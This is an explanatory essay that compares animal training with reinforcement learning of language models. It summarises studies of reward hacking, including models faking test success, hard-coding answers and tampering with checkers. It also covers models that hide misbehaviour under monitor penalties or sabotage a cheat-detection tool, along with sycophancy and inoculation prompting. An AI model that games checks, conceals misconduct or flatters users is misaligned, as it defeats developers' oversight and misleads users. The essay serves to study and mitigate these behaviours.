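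| 8,994 qualified British dogs (Caron-Lormier and colleagues) | 14.5% withdrawn for behaviour, 13.5% for health, 71.9% retired | Includes both |

The 17% and the 14.5% describe almost the same group of failures, about 1,300 dogs. The second percentage is lower only because its total includes dogs withdrawn for health.

Guide dogs are released from training mainly because of their behaviour, and fear and distraction are common problems. Martin, Roberts and Bozkurt (2024) report in *Preliminary Analysis of Collar Sensors for Guide Dog Training* that fearfulness was the most prominent personality problem at The Seeing Eye.

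Schools retrain some of the dogs that fail. Martin and colleagues write that "of the 40% of the returned dogs, 53% later graduated", which probably means that schools returned 40% of failed dogs to training and 53% of those succeeded. If so, about 21% of the dogs that failed at first eventually graduated. With a first-time failure rate of 50%, that would raise the overall graduation rate from 50% to about 61%. But schools presumably retrain the dogs they think most likely to improve, so the 53% doesn't show how well retraining would work for the rest.

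Among qualified dogs, the most common behavioural reasons for withdrawal were anxiety about surroundings (321 dogs), unwillingness to work (311) and fear or aggression (226). Half the dogs withdrawn for fear or aggression had worked for less than 21 months, while half of those withdrawn for unwillingness had worked for more than four years. A final test can therefore miss problems that take years to appear. More partnerships broke down than the British figures show, because the charity did not count a dog as withdrawn if it could retrain the dog or match it with another owner.

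### Predicting which dogs will succeed

Schools would save much of the cost of training dogs that fail if they could identify them earlier. Solomon, Shamis and colleagues tried this in *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (2026), using records of 990 dogs at the Israel Guide Dog Center. Just before formal training, trainers had scored each dog on a behaviour checklist and usually added written comments. A language model turned the comments into numbers, such as counts of favourable and unfavourable remarks, and a separate program predicted each dog's outcome.

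Predictions from the checklist alone were right 68% of the time, no better than predicting failure for every dog, since 676 of the 990 failed. Adding the comments raised accuracy to about 76%. The best version had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen successful dog above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 83% of the time.

Suppose the school had used this version to decide which dogs to train, with a cut-off low enough to keep about 80% of the future successes. Based on the reported rates, it would have admitted about 426 dogs, of which 251 would have succeeded. It would have spared about 501 unsuitable dogs from training but also turned away 63 good ones. With a cut-off that keeps 90% of the successes, it would have turned away 31 good dogs but admitted 264 unsuitable ones instead of 175. For the strictest cut-off, Solomon and colleagues' table gives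 a precision of 62%, so more than a third of the selected dogs were unsuitable, although they say that this cut-off admits virtually no unsuitable dogs.

All the dogs came from one centre. Dogs kept for breeding counted as successes and dogs that went on to help people with other disabilities counted as failures, so the outcome didn't exactly measure success as a guide. The centre also uses the same assessment to choose its breeding dogs, so some of the outcomes the program predicted were decisions that staff had based on the scores it was given. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the comments mostly add what experienced trainers already know.

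### How much is training?

A graduate guide dog's performance reflects breeding, rearing, selection and shaping together. Suppose a group of dogs averages 50 points on a guiding test before training, and training raises every dog's score by 10. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 and the school graduates the top half, the graduates average 72. They appear to have gained 22 points over the original average, but 12 of those points come from leaving out the lower half.

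The British records suggest that the dogs' origins matter a great deal. By Asher and colleagues' counts, 37% of the dogs the charity had bred were withdrawn for behavioural reasons, in training or later, compared with 67% of those it had bought from outside. Both groups went through the charity's puppy walking and guide training, so differences in formal training probably don't explain the gap. Genes and the first weeks of life could both contribute. Asher and colleagues add that staff may have expected less of the outside dogs and withdrawn them sooner.

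Breeding can also raise the success rate without any change in training. Hip problems once disqualified about 30% of guide dogs, according to Martin and colleagues, and breeding programmes made that share negligible. Bray and colleagues point out that better selection tests find good candidates more efficiently but do not improve the pool they come from.

Training still matters, since no dog stops at kerbs for a blind handler without it. But the success of a school's graduates doesn't show how well its shaping methods would work on an ordinary dog. To measure that, a school would have to assign similar dogs at random to two methods and count every dog that started, including those it later released. The macaque programme's results have the same limitation, because it picked its six animals for boldness.

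### Choosing among training runs

AI developers also select among models. They may train a model several times from different random starting points, save checkpoints along the way, and keep the checkpoint that scores best. That score overstates what the training method usually achieves. The OLMo run that reached 80% with random rewards, for example, was the best of 16.

Part of the winner's lead may also be luck. Suppose 16 checkpoints can each solve 50% of problems, and a developer tests each on 100 problems. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 59%, but the winner will score only about 50% on new problems. If the checkpoints' true abilities instead vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of five points, the best score will average about 62% and the winner's true ability about 56%.

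Selection can favour cheating too. Suppose 20 checkpoints would all score within about three points of 60%, but one has learned a trick that adds 15 points without solving anything. The developer will almost always choose that one, even though the other 19 don't use the trick. Testing on new problems of the same kind would not expose it, because the trick would work on them as well.

A developer can copy one good checkpoint for every user, so a training method that fails 19 times out of 20 may still be worth using. A guide dog school has to train another dog for each owner, and it pays for the failures each time.

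Both need a second, different test after they have made their choice. *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* (Bremhorst, Mongillo and colleagues, 2018) describes how Austrian law requires this. Independent examiners first test the dog with its trainer. If it passes, it goes to live and work with its new owner, and the examiners test the two together before the dog officially qualifies. A dog that had been relying on its trainer's habits could pass the first test but would probably struggle in the second. The equivalent for a checkpoint would be a second test with new problems and a different grader.

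## Removing behaviour that training has produced by mistake

When a guide dog school releases a fearful dog, it solves the school's problem but doesn't change the dog. Karen Pryor, the former head trainer at Sea Life Park, listed eight ways to deal with unwanted behaviour. The first was getting rid of the animal, which she called "shoot the dog". Trainers who want to keep the animal need one of the other seven. Similarly, when RL teaches a language model to cheat on programming tests, developers can discard the model and train another, or try to change what it has learned.

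### Pryor's eight methods

The eight methods come from Pryor's 1984 book *Don't Shoot the Dog*, and a reader's summary, *Don't shoot the dog book notes*, lists them all. The table applies them to a dog that barks at its owner for attention and to a model that cheats on tests.

| Method | The barking dog | The cheating model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the animal | Find it another home | Go back to an earlier version and retrain |
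| Punishment | Squirt it with water when it barks | Subtract reward when a monitor detects cheating |
| Negative reinforcement | Stop an unpleasant noise when it goes quiet | No separate counterpart |
| Extinction | Ignore the barking | Repair the tests so that cheating fails |
| Reward an incompatible behaviour | Give attention when it holds a toy in its mouth | Reward only solutions that also pass hidden tests |
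| Reward the absence of the behaviour | Give attention after each quiet minute | Reward any attempt without cheating |
| Put the behaviour on cue | Reward barking only after "speak", then stop saying it | Ask for cheating in training, then stop asking |
| Change the motivation | Give it more company | Set problems that it can solve honestly |

Negative reinforcement is not a separate method for an RL agent, because the agent gets a single number for each action and ending a penalty is the same as giving a higher reward. Animals can respond to the two differently. For example, Fauna the sheep responded when the trainer moved away, even though she would not respond to food.

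The right method depends on what maintains the behaviour, as it did with the Copenhagen tiger. Ignoring a dog that barks for attention may work, but ignoring one that barks at passing cars probably won't, because the owner's attention does not reward that barking.

### Punishment

Wise (2021), in *Notes from “Don’t Shoot the Dog”*, quotes Pryor's main objection to punishment. Many dogs behave well on the lead, which the owner can jerk, but are unreliable off it, because they have learned that the lead means they can be punished. Owners also get the timing wrong. An owner who hits a dog for being slow when it finally comes to a call has punished it for coming.

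Controlled studies of dogs have produced conflicting results on how well punishment works. China, Mills and Cooper (2020) compared shock collars with reward-based training in 63 dogs that ignored their owners when off the lead, and found that rewards worked at least as well. Johnson and Wynne (2024) trained 19 dogs to stop chasing a moving lure. The dogs with shock collars stopped within two sessions, though they yelped at some of the shocks. The dogs trained with food were still chasing it after five sessions, probably because chasing is rewarding in itself and the food had to compete with it.

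*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalising detected misbehaviour can teach a language model to conceal it.

### Extinction and the burst

When barking stops bringing attention, a dog may at first bark more, which trainers call an extinction burst. An owner who holds out for ten minutes and then gives in has rewarded louder and longer barking than before, in effect shaping the dog to bark that way.

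Bursts are less common than people often assume. Lerman and Iwata (1995) examined 113 records of extinction, mostly from the treatment of people with serious behaviour problems. The behaviour increased at first in 24% of them. It did so in 36% of cases when therapists used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with another method, such as rewarding something else. These were not randomised comparisons, so the cases treated with extinction alone may have differed in other ways.

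Extinction can fail in RL for a reason that has no parallel in dogs. Suppose a model cheats on 99% of its attempts, and developers repair the tests so that cheating always fails. Suppose also that its honest attempts succeed half the time. Under group relative policy optimisation, a group of eight attempts will then contain a success only about 4% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^8 \approx 0.04.$$

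In the other 96% of groups, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. A dog whose barking earns no reward will usually try something else eventually, but this model mostly goes on cheating unless its developers add easier problems or return to a checkpoint from before cheating became its usual behaviour. An algorithm that calculates its baseline from past rewards would do better at first.

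### The pause after an error

Marine mammal trainers often use a milder way of withholding reward. After an error, the trainer stays still and expressionless for about three seconds, then gives the animal another chance to earn a fish. They call this the least reinforcing scenario, and SeaWorld's trainers helped to spread it in the early 1990s. Trainers avoid frowning or repeating the signal because an animal that works partly for company may find even those reactions rewarding. The quick second chance should limit frustration.

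The evidence for the pause is mostly trainers' experience, and it is unclear how the pause works. A pause that reliably means "no fish" could become a mild punishment, and if an easy request always follows it, the animal could learn that errors lead to easy fish. Testing it would require comparing animals that get the pause with animals whose trainers simply carry on. In the nearest test, a 2015 master's thesis, Rotenberg taught dogs a new trick and found that those that heard a signal after each error made less progress than those that heard nothing. However, that signal was a sound, and the marine trainers' pause is meant to avoid giving any signal.

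### Rewarding something else

Extinction does not teach the animal what to do instead, so trainers usually combine it with rewards for another behaviour. Dorey and colleagues (2009) did this with a captive olive baboon that injured itself. They first tested the cause and established that the baboon was doing it for human attention. They then ignored the self-injury and gave attention for lip-smacking, a friendly gesture, and the self-injury declined. The result comes from only one animal.

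Rewarding the absence of a behaviour can work for a reason other than the one the trainer intends. Protopopova and Wynne (2015) gave shelter dogs treats for not barking or jumping when someone walked past. Giving treats regardless of what the dogs were doing worked about as well, and when staff used this simpler method throughout the shelter, unwanted behaviour fell by about two-thirds. The dogs may have stopped barking because they had learned to expect food when someone walked past, which changed their motivation. Oatis the ram lost his fear in much the same way.

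One sign that motivation matters in RL comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models to learn to cheat so that it could study the consequences. Models cheated more consistently after the team switched to harder programming problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. This fits the idea that models cheat more when honest work is rarely rewarded, although the team also changed other parts of the training.

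### Putting a behaviour on cue

Pryor's most surprising method for removing an unwanted behaviour is to train the animal to do it on cue. To stop a dog barking, the owner teaches it to bark when it hears "speak", rewards barking only after that word, and then stops saying it. The cue has full control if the dog barks promptly on hearing it, does not bark without it, does not bark at other cues, and does nothing else in response to it. The most important condition is that the behaviour does not occur without the cue, and Skinner's pigeon met it by stretching its neck only while a light was on.

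Some clinical evidence supports the principle. Hanley, Iwata and Thompson (2001) worked with people who had learned to ask for attention or food instead of hurting themselves, but then asked constantly. Coloured cards showed when asking would work, and the participants mostly stopped asking at other times. Controlled comparisons with Pryor's other methods are hard to find.

### How cheating spread in Anthropic's models

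In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before any test had run. They then trained the model by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable.

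At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own project, 12% of the time it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half its answers included reasoning about how to appear better aligned than it was. When training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere, it is called emergent misalignment.

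Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to make the model's safety training more varied. The third, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, was to add a single line to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that presented cheating as acceptable during training. With that line, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment fell by 75–90%.

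The model still cheated when the line gave it permission, but the cheating no longer spread to other misbehaviour, apparently because cheating with permission is less likely to teach a model to break rules in general. The study shows only that cheating can spread in this way, since Anthropic chose the vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

### Asking for the behaviour in training

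Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* had introduced the method a month earlier. They used supervised training instead of RL, and tested whether the unwanted behaviour itself would disappear once the request for it was removed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. During training, they told the model to write code that works only on the provided test and fails on everything else. When tested without this instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained on the same answers without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct solutions than before training. Although every training example was a cheat, the model had probably learned Python syntax and the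 answer format from them.

The same paper tested a spurious cue much like the one that misled the cancer dogs. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. When the training prompt stated this pattern, the model relied less on the cue in later tests where the pattern was reversed. The method also reduced harassment in replies to Reddit posts, and agreement with users' wrong maths answers.

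Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. They also found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of training data, while the model still learned the narrow task.

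Their explanation is that the request makes the examples less surprising. In supervised training, the push towards an example answer shrinks as the model's probability of producing it grows. For a single yes-or-no choice with probability $p$, the push is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log\sigma(z) = 1 - p,$$

where $z$ is the model's internal score for "yes" and $p = \sigma(z)$. A model that would cheat 5% of the time gets a push of 0.95 from an example of cheating. If the request raises the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.2, so training has much less to change.

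This explanation predicts that requests which bring out more of the behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. But their requests also worked on one Qwen model that none of them had made cheat before training, so the explanation is incomplete. It also doesn't predict some effects of wording. One instruction used to inoculate against sycophancy told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

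### Later tests

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives results for larger models trained on hard-coded programming answers. The training data for the inoculated models also included some clean examples, which probably account for part of the improvement. The figures are the share of new problems on which each model hard-coded its answer.

| Model | No inoculation | Inoculated, no request | Inoculated, user asks for cheating |
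|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The behaviour almost disappeared when nobody asked for it, but returned on request. Training doesn't explain all of the last column, since the original Gemma model already hard-coded 97% of its answers when asked, and the original Qwen and OLMo models hard-coded 32% and 40%.

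In RL, results have varied much more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could tamper with the program checking its answer. With an extra line in the training prompt, two Qwen models tampered nearly 100% of the time, but they almost never did when the line was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation on programming tasks still cheated on 23–45% of problems, depending on the system prompt, and results differed greatly between runs.

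*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail and models had to cheat to earn reward. Over five runs per condition, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but inoculated models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

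Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation. Their 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to cheat under all six prompts they tried, and it learned soonest when the prompt encouraged cheating. On two tests, the inoculated versions were the most misaligned. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and their models showed little misalignment to prevent.

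Learning to cheat does not always make a model misbehave in other ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of coding tasks that could be cheated. Both learned to cheat, and some of the cheating carried over to new kinds of task, but neither became broadly misaligned, even though supervised training can make both models misaligned. One possible reason Anthropic's models behaved differently is that they had been given documents or prompts about cheating, which may have led them to treat it as part of a bad character. Nobody had told Kimi K2.5 or GPT-OSS-120b about the cheats beforehand.

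Forbidding the behaviour does not replace inoculation. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strong prohibition partway through training, cheating dropped briefly and then recovered because it still earned reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models but did not prevent it. Anthropic's study had found that prohibitions could make the spread worse, because a model that cheats anyway is practising disobedience, but Yudelson and Ivanov did not see this effect.

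Inoculation has drawbacks of its own. A model asked to misbehave starts misbehaving sooner, as *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found with risky advice. Some models refuse the request, so the request never brings out the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed, possibly for this reason. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

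Sycophancy has been particularly hard to remove. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a model has to stop agreeing with a user's false claim and also give the right answer. Inoculation rarely got models to give the right answer. Animal trainers face a similar difficulty, so they reward an alternative behaviour while they extinguish the old one.

Developers use the method despite these failures. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

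### How far inoculation resembles a cue

Inoculation looks like Pryor's method of putting a behaviour on cue. In *Countdown-Code* it nearly meets her most important conditions, because the models cheated when the inoculation line was present and almost never without it.

It does worse on the other two tests of a proper cue. A dog trained to bark on cue does not bark at other words, but Tan and colleagues found that several prompts they had never used in training could bring back misalignment. Africa and Holmes cite evidence that a sentence similar in form to the request can do this even if it means the opposite. A proper cue also produces only the behaviour it was trained to produce. In some of Africa and Holmes's models, a request for reckless advice about subjects such as extreme sports led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12–32% of the time.

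Part of the reason is that the two procedures train different things. Skinner's pigeon learned to stop stretching in the dark because stretching then earned nothing. Plain inoculation has no equivalent of the dark, because every training example includes the request. The model never learns what to do without the request, so it falls back on its earlier behaviour. Adding clean examples without the request, as Africa and Holmes did, brings the method closer to animal training.

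The content of a cue also matters far more to a language model than to an animal. A trainer could use the word "banana" as the cue for barking, but in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" gave much less protection than a request for cheating. However, Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed training prompt, even an unrelated one, can become a cue for a behaviour, so that the model shows it less when the prompt is missing. Some of what looks like inoculation may therefore be ordinary cue learning, which can also suppress behaviour that the developers wanted to keep.

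A dog owner can stop saying "speak", but the developer of a public model can't stop users from typing a request. Africa and Holmes tried to solve this with an invented token, a unit of text that no user can type. They taught an otherwise unchanged model what the token meant, used it in place of the English request, and deleted it before testing. In the extreme sports experiment, Qwen then gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when given the English request, compared with 32% after ordinary inoculation. For hard-coding, the rate under the English request fell from 75.6% to 29.7% on Qwen, but only from 80.1% to 73.7% on Gemma. The token did not work against sycophancy or harassment. It also hides the behaviour without removing it, and in two of the three models, someone with the weights could recover much of it.

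The largest difference is timing. Pryor's method deals with a dog that already barks, but developers have to use inoculation during training, so they must know in advance what behaviour they want to prevent.

### Proposals from a neuroscientist

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay on LessWrong, applies lessons from the laboratory more directly. Its author is a neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice with operant conditioning. Alex Turner, who had argued that reward is not what RL agents pursue, suggested writing it. The essay dates from about December 2025, since the author mentions attending that year's San Diego Alignment Workshop and NeurIPS. Its six suggestions are to train early, let the learner retry after an error, vary the irrelevant context, keep reinforcing after deployment, use a form of marker, and prevent over-generalisation, which the author considers self-evident.

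According to the essay, newly weaned rats learn arbitrary tasks quickly and reliably, while adults learn them slowly. The author suspects that feedback on values would also have a deeper effect if developers gave it from the earliest stages of a language model's training.

Some evidence suggests that changes to pretraining can reduce unwanted behaviour. Korbak and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text as good or bad from the start, and got less toxic output than when they trained on ordinary text and corrected the model afterwards. Tice and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, which reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Part of that improvement remained after later training.

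*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared two models that had alignment pretraining with one that did not. After training that causes emergent misalignment, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time, so the pretraining gave no protection against later bad training. Inoculation, which requests the bad behaviour in the prompts used during training, cut the rate to 0.2–0.3% in all three.

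Jose and Stastny got a worse result. Before RL, they trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable and useful to developers. The model's answers then favoured cheating, even under pressure to change them. But when it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25–0.36 for models trained without the documents. Documents that linked cheating to a particular ethical outlook did carry over as intended, perhaps because they did not have to overcome an existing association. According to Jose and Stastny's summary of a related OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the benefits of early documents mostly disappeared in more realistic tests.

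These later studies used documents rather than reward, so they do not test the essay's exact proposal. But they suggest that a model's statements early in training are a poor guide to what it will learn later.

The essay recommends letting the learner retry after an error. If a rat picks the wrong door, for example, the trainer would show it which door had the food and repeat the same trial at once. The shared mouse protocol also repeats easy trials after an error. For language models, the essay suggests returning to the point where the reasoning went wrong and rewarding a better continuation.

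Common RL methods already give a model several attempts at the same problem, but the attempts are independent. Bensal and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the essay's idea in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection and tried again, and if the second attempt succeeded, training rewarded the reflection. This improved results by as much as 34.7% on writing equations and 18.1% on calling software functions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a developer used corrected errors to counter cheating by its coding agents, which had been looking up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. The developer wrote training examples that keep the original mistake visible and then correct it, and also repaired and audited the training tasks.

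Removing unwanted behaviour works well only if the weights change. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) showed models their own failed attempts in the prompt, without further training, and the models often repeated the failures even when instructed to do something different.

The best-supported proposal is to vary the irrelevant context during training. A dog that learns to sit in a training class may not sit at home, because the park, the trainer and the biscuit were all part of what it learned. When Anthropic gave its cheating model safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training fixed the misalignment in both settings. Riché and Warncke's finding about fixed prompts also supports the proposal, and they found that rephrasing the training prompt made behaviour less dependent on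 it. The author suspected that developers already did much of this and could do more.

**Trained behaviour needs continued reinforcement after deployment.** A puppy that has learned not to jump up will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule. The essay originally assumed that language models also keep learning from individual users. The author revised the essay after readers pointed out that developers usually freeze a model's weights before release.

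Extinction has no direct counterpart in a deployed model with fixed weights, which can go unrewarded for years without losing anything it learned, good or bad. The essay's example of a well-trained dog that steals a whole Thanksgiving turkey is closer to how a model loses trained behaviour, because that one large reward may undo years of training. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training on ten harmful examples removed much of GPT-3.5's safety training.

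Some developers do keep training on feedback from users. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor reported that it was updating its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. That April, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and it later said that the ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users can reinforce the wrong behaviour, as a family does when it laughs at a puppy for jumping up, so continued reinforcement helps only if the people giving it reward the right thing.

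A developer who finds a bad habit after release can also change the model's instructions. If a coding agent often fails to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, an added instruction to report them might reduce the omissions. But the instruction would not change the weights, so the habit could return wherever the model runs without it.
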